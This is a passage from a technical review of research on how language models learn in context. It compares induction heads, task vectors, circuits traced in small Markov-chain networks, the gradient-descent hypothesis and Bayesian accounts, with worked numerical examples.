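Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that induction heads are best understood as a subset of recognition heads. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20 percent for recognition, but only in the top 50 percent for learning. Removing either induction heads or recognition heads had much the same effect: the model no longer answered from the label set. The researchers add that Yin and Steinhardt had found a strong overlap between induction heads and FV heads.

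That misstates the earlier result. Yin and Steinhardt reported correlated scores but little or no overlap between the top heads, and little effect on few-shot accuracy from removing induction heads that weren't also FV heads. The two studies differ in several ways that could produce opposite conclusions:

| | Yin and Steinhardt | Yang, Cho and Inoue |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the induction score | Random tokens, then the same tokens again | Ordinary classification prompts |
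| Attention that counts | To the token that followed the earlier copy | To the label of any demonstration |
| Heads compared with induction heads | FV heads, chosen by their effect on the answer | Recognition heads, chosen by the direction of their output |
| Rule for removing induction heads | Spare the top 2 percent of FV heads | Spare none |
| Tasks | 19, many with open-ended answers | Seven, all with fixed labels |

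The papers probably disagree about overlap mostly because they score induction differently. Yang, Cho and Inoue's broader score is high for any head that attends to the labels in a classification prompt. Ordinary induction heads do this because the prompt ends in a colon and a label followed each earlier colon. But the score is also high for other heads that read labels, including the FV heads in which Todd and colleagues saw no induction pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt would not count those as induction heads. The broader score also counts attention to right and wrong labels alike, so a link with finding the label set was likely from the start.

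The rule for removing heads explains much of the remaining contrast. Yang, Cho and Inoue acknowledge that removing the top induction heads also removes some high-ranking recognition heads. Those shared heads could cause the whole effect of removing the induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt argued about FV heads in earlier studies. The choice of tasks also adds to the contrast, since copying helps more with classification.

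Even with the broader score, "subset" is too strong. In Llama 3 8B, the top 3 percent of induction heads are at layer 17 on average, like the learning heads, and nine or ten layers before the recognition heads. The top-3-percent lists of induction and recognition heads are the same length, so one could be a subset of the other only if they were identical, and their different average depths show that they are not. Many heads that attend to labels must therefore do something other than raise the labels' scores directly.

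One could distinguish the explanations by computing both induction scores for every head in a single model, then removing the heads that pass the random-token test while keeping the top recognition heads. If the model still answered from the label set, it would not be finding the labels by ordinary copying.

Gao and Gao's results suggest that induction-like heads can either find the possible labels or choose among them. They describe their label-matching heads as induction heads that match on a class rather than on a token. A head that attends to whatever followed earlier colons will find every label in the prompt, and so supplies the label set, while one that attends to whatever followed earlier compliments will find mostly "foo", and so chooses a label.

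## Small networks whose whole mechanism can be traced

An attention head that seems to learn from the prompt may instead be applying knowledge from training. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in its training text. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial data. They choose the training tasks, so they can test the network on a task they know it has never encountered. The networks are also small enough for researchers to trace most of the computation.

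### Predicting random sequences

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained small networks on Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In one chain, state B might follow state A 90 percent of the time, and in another only 20 percent.

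Their chains had ten states, so a 10 × 10 table of probabilities describes each one. Before training, they drew K tables at random and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one of the K chains, generated up to 256 states from it, and trained the network to predict every next state. The sequences had no labels showing which chain generated them. The network had two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer.

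There are no demonstrations or queries here, but the network still has to use earlier text to predict what comes next. It can do this in four ways:

| | From single states | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting (generalising)** | Predict each state in proportion to how often it has appeared | Predict each state in proportion to how often it has followed the current one |
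| **Retrieval (memorising)** | Use the frequencies of states to identify the training chain, then use that chain's stored probabilities | Use the pairs to identify the training chain, then use that chain's stored probabilities |

The researchers defined an ideal version of each strategy and checked throughout training which one the network's predictions most resembled. Every network began by counting single states. With few training chains, it moved on to retrieval, first from single states and gradually from pairs. With many chains, it switched abruptly from counting single states to counting pairs. For some intermediate numbers of chains, it counted pairs for a while and then gradually shifted to retrieval.

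### The same context, two predictions

Both strategies are applications of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a chain once some of its output is known:

P(chain | context) = P(context | chain) × P(chain) / P(context)

P(chain) is the chain's probability before any of the sequence appears. For retrieval, only the K training chains have a probability above zero, while for counting, every possible chain is equally likely.

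Suppose the training data contained only two chains, equally likely beforehand, which differ only in how often B follows A. The probability is 0.9 in the first chain and 0.2 in the second. In the context, B follows A in two of three cases. The probabilities of those three cases are

first chain: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

second chain: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032

Dividing each by their sum, 0.113, gives the first chain a probability of 0.72 and the second 0.28. Retrieval therefore predicts B after the next A with a probability of 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.70. Simple counting predicts 2/3, or 0.67. (The ideal counter in the study adds one to the count for each state, which keeps it from being too confident after a few cases and hardly matters after many.)

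The two answers are too close for this prediction to show which strategy a network uses, but an unseen chain can distinguish them. If B follows A half the time in a long sequence, counting approaches 0.5, while retrieval can only choose between 0.9 and 0.2. One A followed by B and one not followed by B have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the first chain and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the second. After 20 occurrences of A, ten of them followed by B, the second chain is (0.16/0.09)¹⁰, or about 315, times as probable as the first. Retrieval therefore predicts about 0.2, and more context only increases the weight on the wrong chain.

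Retrieval has the advantage on familiar chains because it needs less evidence. With 128 training chains, ideal retrieval from pairs came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while ideal counting needed about 10,000 to do comparably well.

### Two traced circuits

To find out how the network carries out each strategy, Gibson and colleagues treated it as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They cut one connection at a time, by replacing the vector it carried with an average, and measured how much the predictions changed. Then they cut all but the important connections at once and checked that the network still behaved much as before.

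The circuit for counting pairs is a statistical induction head. As in ordinary induction, the first attention head records the previous state at every position, and the second finds the positions that came just after an earlier copy of the current state. Unlike in ordinary induction, the second head averages the states at all those positions. If B followed A in two of three cases, B makes up two thirds of the average, which the last feed-forward layer turns into probabilities. The traced version also passed information through the first feed-forward layer, though an induction head doesn't strictly need that layer.

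The circuit for retrieval from pairs starts in the same way but then does something quite different:

1. The first attention head again records the previous state at every position.
2. The first feed-forward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector.
3. The second attention head attends about equally to all positions and averages these vectors. The result is a task vector for the whole sequence.
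4. The second feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the next state.

In symbols, with λ for the encoding and ψ for the last step:

task vector = average of λ(previous state, state) over all positions

prediction = ψ(current state, task vector)

The circuit needs the feed-forward layer for the encoding in step 2 because attention heads alone can only add a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one. With this kind of encoding, the pairs AB and BA together would give the same total as AA and BB, so the average would show how often each state occurred but not which states followed which.

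The researchers tested the task vector by transplanting it between sequences. They ran the network on a sequence from one chain, but replaced the second attention head's output with the output it had produced on a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted what the other chain would do from the current state. This resembles what Hendel and colleagues did with language models, but here the researchers knew every chain the network could have stored. They also trained simple classifiers on the task vectors and found that when K was fairly small for the size of the network, the vectors mainly encoded which training chain was likely, not the pair statistics themselves.

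The tracing is less complete for the networks with 64 and 128 chains. Their retrieval circuit did poorly on its own, and the researchers had to restore many more connections to recover performance. Transplanting the task vector still worked in those networks, so the general structure is probably right even though other parts contribute.

A task vector can also support counting. The researchers built a stripped-down network that had the encoding, averaging and decoding steps but could not form an induction head. It learned to predict unseen chains nearly as well as ideal pair counting when it trained on a very large number of chains and its task vector had about 100 dimensions or more, enough to hold the full table of probabilities. A vector can therefore encode a task that the network has just learned from its context. The experiments on language models had not settled this, because their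 transplanted vectors mostly triggered familiar tasks.

### A race and a limit on storage

Two values of K separate the three outcomes. The lower one is about 94 chains, and Gibson and colleagues explain it as a race. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more of them. They describe the network's output as a blend:

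prediction = g × counting + (1 − g) × retrieval

Training increases g whenever counting gives the correct next state a higher probability than retrieval does. The circuit with the larger share also receives more of the training signal, so a small early lead tends to grow, even if the other circuit would eventually have done better.

Two interventions support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained the first head's attention to the previous state at a tenth of its normal rate, and the threshold roughly doubled. This didn't change what the network could compute, so a limit on capacity can't explain the increase. In the other, they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain had produced each training sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Chance also affects whether an induction head forms early. Among networks trained on 94 chains from 64 different sets of starting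 weights, some formed one early and others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

The upper threshold, about 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on capacity. The researchers estimated it indirectly, because a network that is still counting pairs might switch to retrieval with more training. The time between the start of pair counting and the switch grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would become infinite at K = 7,000. The share of chains that a network memorised also fell as K rose, and a straight line fitted to those shares reaches zero at about K = 5,000. In the stripped-down network, the size of the task vector and the layers that decode it limited capacity most. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the threshold about tenfold, while the depth of the encoder made little difference.

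Between the two thresholds, the ability to predict new chains is temporary. Counting develops first because it is quicker to learn. But training only rewards predictions on the K training chains, and retrieval predicts those better, so the network slowly memorises them and gets worse at new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the same rise and fall across several artificial tasks when the number of training tasks was moderate.

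Gibson and colleagues also have an explanation for why induction heads form so suddenly. They reduced the network to a version in which two numbers matter most: how strongly the first head attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second head matches the current state against the records. Neither reduces the loss much without the other, so the loss stays flat at first. Slight regularities in the data push both numbers up, and once they are large enough the loss drops steeply. The theory predicts how the wait before the drop depends on sequence length. The prediction held in a more standard network with simple training, but failed with rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order that many language models use.

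### A mixture of algorithms

The task and the four strategies come from an earlier study by Park and colleagues, who concentrated on behaviour. They tested whether a network used pairs of consecutive states by shuffling the context, which preserves how often each state appears but removes information about which state follows which. They tested for retrieval by giving the network sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

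They then fitted the network's predictions as a weighted sum of the four strategies, using nonnegative weights that added up to 1. The fit was almost perfect in every setting. With 64 training chains, most of the weight moved from counting single states to counting pairs, and after about 1,000 training steps it slowly shifted to retrieval from pairs. Weights fitted only on familiar chains also predicted how well the network would do on new ones, including when its performance would get worse.

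Park and colleagues concluded from this that in-context learning is best thought of as a mixture of algorithms rather than one capability, and that claims about it may not hold across settings. A good fit to the outputs is not quite enough to show that a model mixes algorithms, because a single computation could produce predictions that lie between those of two ideal strategies. Park and colleagues also note that all four strategies are forms of Bayesian inference with different starting assumptions. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues later traced are better evidence for separate mechanisms, although the two pair-based circuits share their first step.

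The warning about different settings is well supported. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before it counted pairs, presumably because a wider network memorises faster. With only two states instead of ten, pair counting almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. In this task a larger network is more likely to retrieve, whereas Pan and colleagues found that larger language models were better at learning from abstract labels. The two results may be compatible if language models train on text too varied for them to memorise every task, but neither study tested that.

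### Choosing among functions from training

A new chain from the same random process is still fairly similar to the training chains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave networks a harder test in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on prompts of input-output pairs, where each input had 20 numbers. Each prompt used a new function from the same family, such as linear functions. They then tested the network on a different family, such as quadratic functions.

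With enough demonstrations, the network's error was close to that of the best function in its training family. A network trained on linear functions treated quadratic data much as if it were fitting a straight line. Its error also jumped at exactly 20 demonstrations, as the error of linear regression is known to do when the number of data points equals the number of unknowns.

Researchers trained another network on three families of functions (linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks) and tested it on four new families, including cubic and square-root functions. On each new family, it did about as well as the best of the networks trained on only one family. It seems to have selected the most suitable family from training instead of learning a new one. For a simplified case, Wang and colleagues proved that the demonstrations shift weight towards training functions that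 fit them well and those whose training inputs resembled the inputs in the prompt.

They also tested abstract labels, using a task in which the network had to compute a linear function and report the result with arbitrary labels given only in the demonstrations. Training with more labels helped networks handle unseen ones, but not when the underlying function was quadratic. As with the film reviews marked "foo" and "bar", the networks had learned new names for a familiar distinction.

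Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3-8B. They replaced the words of the prompt with word vectors, which a random linear rule sorted into ten classes. The model's accuracy stayed close to chance, 10 percent, even with hundreds of examples. It did much better when the query appeared among the earlier examples and it could copy the answer. A GPT-2 network trained on this task could do it, so the task was possible. But Llama had never processed text like these prompts, and it may have failed because the format was unfamiliar.

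Whether a task counts as new depends on how the training tasks are described. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, represents families of linear tasks as low-dimensional subspaces and measures diversity by how many directions they don't share. In this model, greater diversity explains why networks appear to generalise beyond their training tasks. A chain or function that was never in the training data can still belong to a space that the data covered well.

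### The gradient-descent hypothesis

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that most reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer does something equivalent while it processes a prompt. The transformer's weights stay fixed, but on this account its activations change as if a smaller model inside it were training on the demonstrations.

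Their basic case is linear regression. The demonstrations are pairs (x, y), and the inner model predicts y as Wx. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error over N pairs makes W equal to η/N times y₁x₁ᵀ + … + y_N x_Nᵀ, the sum from which Dong and colleagues derived their limit on task vectors. Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. The prediction for a query x is then

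Wx = (η/N) × [y₁(x₁ · x) + … + y_N(x_N · x)]

A linear attention head can compute exactly this. It weights each demonstration's output by the dot product of its input with the query, then adds up the weighted outputs. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. The weights are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.2 gives 6, the correct answer for y = 2x.

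When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on such problems, its predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no such layer can do better on this kind of data. The evidence is very strong for this small case, but von Oswald and colleagues expected this mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

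Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the evidence from small networks doesn't extend to language models. The small networks were trained only on prompts of input-output pairs, while language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built solution would also require more than 99.99 percent of the entries in some of LLaMA's matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are much denser. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product, which weakens the sparsity objection.

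The order of the demonstrations is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. In LLaMA-7B, reordering eight demonstrations changed the output probabilities considerably, and by more than in order-sensitive versions of gradient descent. This rules out an exact equivalence, but a model could still approximate gradient descent and be affected by order for other reasons.

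Shen and colleagues also directly compared putting a few demonstrations in LLaMA's prompt with training its weights on the same demonstrations. The ten most probable next tokens agreed less between these two methods than between two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. The difference remained when they trained only part of one layer to imitate a small inner model. They could not test every possible inner model, so they call the hypothesis open rather than refuted.

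*Learning without training* (2025), a newer version of this argument, shows that in a simplified setting the whole context has the same effect as one step of gradient descent on the weights. It presents this as proof that a transformer is capable of such learning. Shen and colleagues had already accepted that transformers can simulate gradient descent, but doubted that language models actually do. The 2025 result doesn't settle that question, and neither do the errors that Wang and colleagues measured, because other methods of finding the best-fitting function would produce similar errors.

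### From small networks to language models

For studying language models, the most useful results from these networks are probably the method of telling retrieval from learning and the two fully described circuits to look for. Language models contain both induction heads and task vectors, so the circuits are plausible candidates. The specific thresholds are not worth applying to language models because they depend on the network's width and the number of states, and nobody can count the tasks in a language model's training text the way one can count chains.

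The competition between circuits may also be weaker in a language model. In the small network, the second layer has only one attention head, which can't both focus on matching positions and average over all of them. A language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so it can use some for each purpose.

During training, language models develop induction heads before FV heads, much as the small network develops the induction circuit before the task-vector circuit when K is between the thresholds. But the shift to the task-vector circuit makes the small network's predictions on new chains worse, while few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising. Either the resemblance is superficial, or the few-shot tasks in those tests were already familiar from training, so retrieval was enough.

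Gibson and colleagues' results suggest a gap in the research on language models. In their retrieval circuit, the attention head only averages evidence that one feed-forward layer must first encode, and another feed-forward layer must turn the task vector into an answer. Most studies of in-context learning in language models remove or transplant the outputs of attention heads, so they could find where a task vector forms and still miss the layers that store the task.

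## A single theory that predicts several modes

The small networks trained on Markov chains use different circuits for counting and retrieval, but both strategies follow Bayes' rule and differ only in which chains they treat as possible. Some researchers think something similar is true of language models. If one calculation predicts both when a model will recognise a familiar task and when it will learn a new one, finding both modes does not show that there are two abilities.

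### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

Xie and colleagues begin with ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict its next word, a model has to infer from the earlier words what kind of document it is processing. They call this hidden feature a concept. A prompt such as "Frida Kahlo was Mexican. Isaac Newton was English. Marie Curie was" is then evidence about the concept behind it. The model doesn't have to commit itself to one concept, because it can weigh them all:

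P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) also splits the calculation into inferring the hidden task and predicting the next token given that task.

Prompts don't look like the training text, which makes the concept harder to infer. In a biography, another person's name rarely follows "Mexican", so every jump between examples is improbable and can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept with enough examples, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples make this easier. The inputs are evidence for the concept as well as the labels, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated inputs often hurt performance more than random labels do.

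To test the theory, they trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Networks trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions gained nothing from examples. The networks trained on five concepts failed when the prompt came from a concept outside those five. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept was possible in training, so this version of the theory explains how a network recognizes a familiar concept but not much about how it would learn a new one.

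### Recognition and learning from one calculation

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, fill this gap by replacing the list of known tasks with groups of similar tasks. In their model, a task is a rule y = wx, with random noise in the outputs during training. The tasks in each group have values of w scattered around a typical value, the group's centre. An ideal predictor starts with a weight for each group and an estimate of w within each group, then updates both using the examples.

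new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the examples under that group

new estimate = (centre + δ × sum of xy) / (1 + δ × sum of x²)

Here δ is the variance of w within a group divided by the variance of the noise. The prediction for a query x is x times the weighted average of the estimates.

Suppose there are two equally common groups, centred on w = 1 and w = −1, with δ = 1/16 (a standard deviation of 0.25 for w and 1 for the noise). Every example in the prompt is the pair (1, 2), which fits y = 2x, a rule far from both centres. After one example, the first group's estimate is (1 + 2/16) / (1 + 1/16) = 1.06 and the second group's is −0.82. An output of 2 is about 43 times as probable under the first group, whose weight rises from 0.5 to 43/44, or 0.98. The prediction for x = 1 is therefore 0.98 × 1.06 − 0.02 × 0.82, or about 1.02. With more examples the numbers are:

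| Examples | Weight of the first group | First group's estimate | Second group's estimate | Prediction for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.06 | −0.82 | 1.02 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 1.20 | −0.40 | 1.20 |
| 16 | over 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 64 | over 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

The first example affects the prediction almost entirely by changing the weights on the groups. The predictor identifies the closest familiar group and answers as if w were about 1, which is recognition (Lin and Lee call it task retrieval). After that the weights barely change, and further examples shift the estimate towards 2, which is learning. The predictor uses the same procedure throughout. If the groups were broader, with δ = 1, a single example would move the first group's estimate to 1.5, so the balance between the modes depends on how tightly the training tasks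 cluster.

Lin and Lee also trained ten-layer transformers on data of this kind. The networks' predictions were close to the ideal ones, but less close when the data had more groups or dimensions. Lin and Lee acknowledge that real training text is much more complicated than noisy straight lines.

### Odd results that the theory predicts

GPT-4 went through a similar sequence when Lin and Lee gave it examples of altered addition, in which the answer was always one more than the true sum. This table shows the percentage of answers that matched each rule:

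| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 50.7 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Addition plus one | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 39.5 | 75.6 | 83.2 |

The first two examples made GPT-4 more likely to add normally, even though both contradicted normal addition. They were good evidence that the task was some kind of addition, and normal addition is by far the most common kind. The later change is harder to interpret, because it could be a shifting estimate, as in the worked case, or a switch to a second rule that GPT-4 had also learned in training.

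Random labels provide a better test because the theory predicted an effect that earlier experiments had missed. A few randomly labelled demonstrations should help a model recognise the task, but many should hurt its performance as it starts to fit the random labels. Pan and colleagues had found that performance stayed flat, but they stopped at 32 demonstrations. Lin and Lee used more demonstrations with Mistral 7B and other models that accept longer prompts. The error rate did begin to rise, and it took far fewer demonstrations than with correct labels.

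The theory also offers an explanation for why one example can be worse than none. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several. Xie and colleagues saw the same dip in some of their artificial data and suspected that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt lowers accuracy at first. Lin and Lee propose that the inputs in the examples can point to the wrong task.

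In their illustration, tasks with w near −1 usually have inputs around 1, while tasks with w near 1 usually have inputs around −1. The prompt combines inputs around 1 with the rule w = 1, so its inputs point to the wrong group of tasks, those with w near −1. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the output noise has a standard deviation of 2, the input in the example (1, 1) is about 7.4 times as probable under the wrong group. The output is only about 1.6 times as probable under the right group, so the example raises the wrong group's relative weight by a factor of about 4.5. In their calculations, the wrong group kept gaining weight until about 32 examples, and the error fell only later, as learning took over. A language model can make a comparable mistake. When Lin and Lee showed GPT-3.5 a question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by a question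 about the colour of bananas, it answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

### Why a network prefers one strategy

Lin and Lee assume that training has already produced an ideal predictor. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a network comes to use one strategy rather than another. They trained small transformers on three artificial problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and labelling noisy items. In each, they compared the network with two Bayesian predictors, one that memorises and one that generalises, which correspond to retrieval and counting in the Markov chains.

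They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two. Training sets the weights:

log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × loss gap − complexity gap

N is the number of training steps. The loss gap is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training data. The complexity gap is how much more complicated the memorising predictor is, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. A third fitted number, β, controls how heavily complexity counts.

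As an invented example, let α = 0.5, γ × loss gap = 0.1, and complexity gap = 10. After 2,500 steps the log-odds are 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5, so the memorising predictor has less than 1 percent of the weight. After 10,000 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 40,000 the memorising predictor has nearly all of it. This is the rise and fall of generalisation seen in the Markov-chain networks. A network first uses the simpler strategy, which doesn't need to store every task, then switches to memorising once the evidence outweighs the extra complexity. If more training tasks doubled the complexity gap to 20, the crossover would move from 10,000 steps to 40,000, so the delay can grow much faster than the gap.

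The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, even in training conditions that were not used to fit its three free parameters, α, β and γ. Across 72 sets of conditions, the averages were an R-squared of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for labelling and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Wurgaft and colleagues also confirmed that the time to the crossover rises more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two crossovers they observed came later than the formula predicts. The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller for wider networks, which would explain why Park and colleagues' wider network memorised faster.

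These results cover only sequences from the training tasks, and only problems with two main strategies, whereas the Markov chains have four. One experiment on those chains is also hard to explain with the formula. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the training of one attention head, their networks needed roughly twice as many training chains to generalise, although the change made neither predictor more complex or more accurate. One could refit the three numbers to match this result, but the explanation would still be how fast each circuit forms.

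### From demonstrations to ordinary text

Lampinen and colleagues claim more broadly that few-shot learning, following instructions and ordinary use of context all lie on one spectrum. They argue that any kind of sequence in which earlier parts help to predict later ones will teach a network some form of in-context learning. Their simplest case of in-context learning is a memory task, in which a network receives an item and has to reproduce it after a delay. A network trained on this task can also reproduce items that were never in its training data.

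Language provides harder cases. In "The sofa won't go through the door because it's too wide", a model has to work out which object must be narrower before it can tell what "it" refers to. Few-shot prompts are a special case in which the useful relation is a parallel repeated from pair to pair. Models also adapt to instructions, statements that an expert wrote the answer, explanations added after answers, and even lists of problems without solutions. *Nested Learning* proposes a different unifying idea, that in-context learning comes from several nested levels of learning.

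Lampinen and colleagues expect the different kinds of in-context learning to interact. Some circuits may be shared, because a model that has worked out a function must apply it in the same way whether it came from examples or from an instruction. The heads that identify a task for both kinds of prompt are evidence for this. Lampinen and colleagues also expect interference, and suggest that models may fail to follow reversed labels because another way of using context, or knowledge from training, interferes. Şahin and colleagues' experiment fits this too, since discouraging copying during training made their model better at capitals and past tenses but worse at sentiment.

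Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that a definition this broad may seem to make the term empty. They reply that a model which uses a truly new definition from its prompt has clearly learned something, and that linking new names to new properties in a story is only slightly different. They add that the kinds of in-context learning differ greatly in how far they generalise. Their argument is a good reason to study these kinds together, but a continuous range of tasks can still depend on several mechanisms.

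### Same predictions, different mechanisms

A Bayesian theory describes what a network computes but not how. Gibson and colleagues showed that an induction head and a task vector can both support nearly ideal predictions for new chains. Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, showed the same pattern of in-context learning as transformers and were more accurate. Matching the theory's predictions therefore can't show that a model has a single mechanism.

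Defenders can accept this and still value the theory for explaining why a strategy appears at all. They can also look for the calculation inside the model, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models symbols from processes with hidden states. Predicting such symbols well requires a probability for each possible hidden state. They could read these probabilities from the residual stream with a linear formula, with peak R-squared values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they changed the activations in the directions they had found, predictions stayed about as good as the intact model's, while control changes did much more damage. This suggests that the models use something like a Bayesian belief, though it doesn't show how many mechanisms produce it.

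Another objection is that almost any behaviour is rational under some set of starting beliefs. Some researchers called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because memorising is the best strategy for the training data, while Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian because generalising is the best strategy for the process that generated the tasks. They argue that the useful question is under which assumptions a network is Bayesian. Their own model partly answers the objection, since it had three adjustable numbers and predicted results in conditions that they hadn't used to fit those numbers. The objection has more force for a language model, because nobody can write down its starting beliefs. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a low average loss isn't enough to establish Bayesian behaviour, and tests networks against Bayes' rule instead of assuming that they follow it.

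### Departures from Bayes' rule

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models on data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of a biased coin. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses and gives heads a probability of 30 percent. It then generates 25 more tosses and predicts again, and it does this many times, starting from the same 50 tosses each time. If the model applies Bayes' rule to data of this kind, the new predictions must still average 30 percent, because the tosses it generated contain no new evidence.

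Most models passed with 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models failed more often with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Uncertainty also shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as observations increased. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

They also point out that long runs are a severe test, because a model with a 1 percent chance of lapsing at each step has a 22 percent chance of at least one lapse over 25 steps and a 63 percent chance over 100. They therefore concentrated on short runs and looked for large departures. A different defence is that a Bayesian model trained on ordinary text might expect order to matter. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples in a prompt aren't independent, so an ideal predictor could respond to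 their order. But this defence relies on being free to choose the starting beliefs, which makes the theory harder to refute.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much worse a model predicts than the ideal Bayesian. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version, with a small adjustment to avoid probabilities near zero. A gap of 0.020 bits means the model gave the actual outcome about 1.4 percent less probability, on average, than the ideal predictor would.

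That gap is small, but after 256 observations counting outcomes gives almost the same answer as Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models' predictions with both methods and found them closer to Bayes' rule. The difference was largest after only a few observations, when plain counting gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't appeared yet. Many sensible methods avoid that mistake, so the comparison rules out only a weak alternative.

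Newer evidence is also divided. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another and whether they match an independently calculated correct answer. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context. This is compatible with Balcells and colleagues' results if models are close to Bayesian when predicting streams of symbols, which resembles their training task, but do worse when reasoning about evidence more broadly.

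## Whether several mechanisms make several abilities

A single Bayesian calculation can predict several modes of in-context learning, while experiments on language models repeatedly find different attention heads that do different things. These results are compatible, so neither shows how many abilities there are. That depends on when two mechanisms count as two abilities, a question psychologists and philosophers of science were debating long before language models existed.

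### Four answers

The argument for treating in-context learning as several abilities starts with how models fail. Llama 2 can still translate but can't repeat nonsense when it loses its token-copying heads, and the reverse happens when it loses its concept-copying heads. Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference depend mostly on different heads, and they can move in opposite directions during training. Researchers divided memory into several kinds on similar evidence. A single name for things a model can lose separately will mislead anyone who uses it to predict what the model can do.

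On the single-function view, in-context learning is the use of earlier text to improve predictions about later text, whatever mechanism the model uses. An induction head and a task vector can both serve this function, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both tell the time. In the small networks that Gibson and colleagues traced, either mechanism could support nearly ideal predictions for new Markov chains. On this view, finding a second mechanism is therefore no reason to divide the ability.

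Another view is that the mechanisms work together as parts of a single ability. To translate a word from examples, a model has to carry over the word's meaning and select the language of the answer, and different heads do these jobs. Sorting reviews under invented labels takes heads that process the review and heads that find the matching label. On this view, damage to different heads causes different errors because each head supplies a different part of the same answer.

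On the label view, "in-context learning" is a name for a set of scores, which people can draw as broadly as they need, so there is no ability to split or keep whole. The very broad definition from Lampinen and colleagues gives this view some support. They say that training on sequences will produce some kind of in-context learning if the best predictor that has seen the earlier part of a sequence would do better than the best one that sees only the current item and its position. That covers matching a verb to its subject in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", telling a river bank from a savings bank, and extending a series of measurements. It is hard to believe that a single ability lies behind all of these. Lampinen and colleagues don't hold the label view, since they expect the different kinds to share circuits and interfere with one another. But they concede that the lines between learning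 within a token, within a context and across contexts are partly artefacts of how researchers build and train models.

### When a dissociation justifies a split

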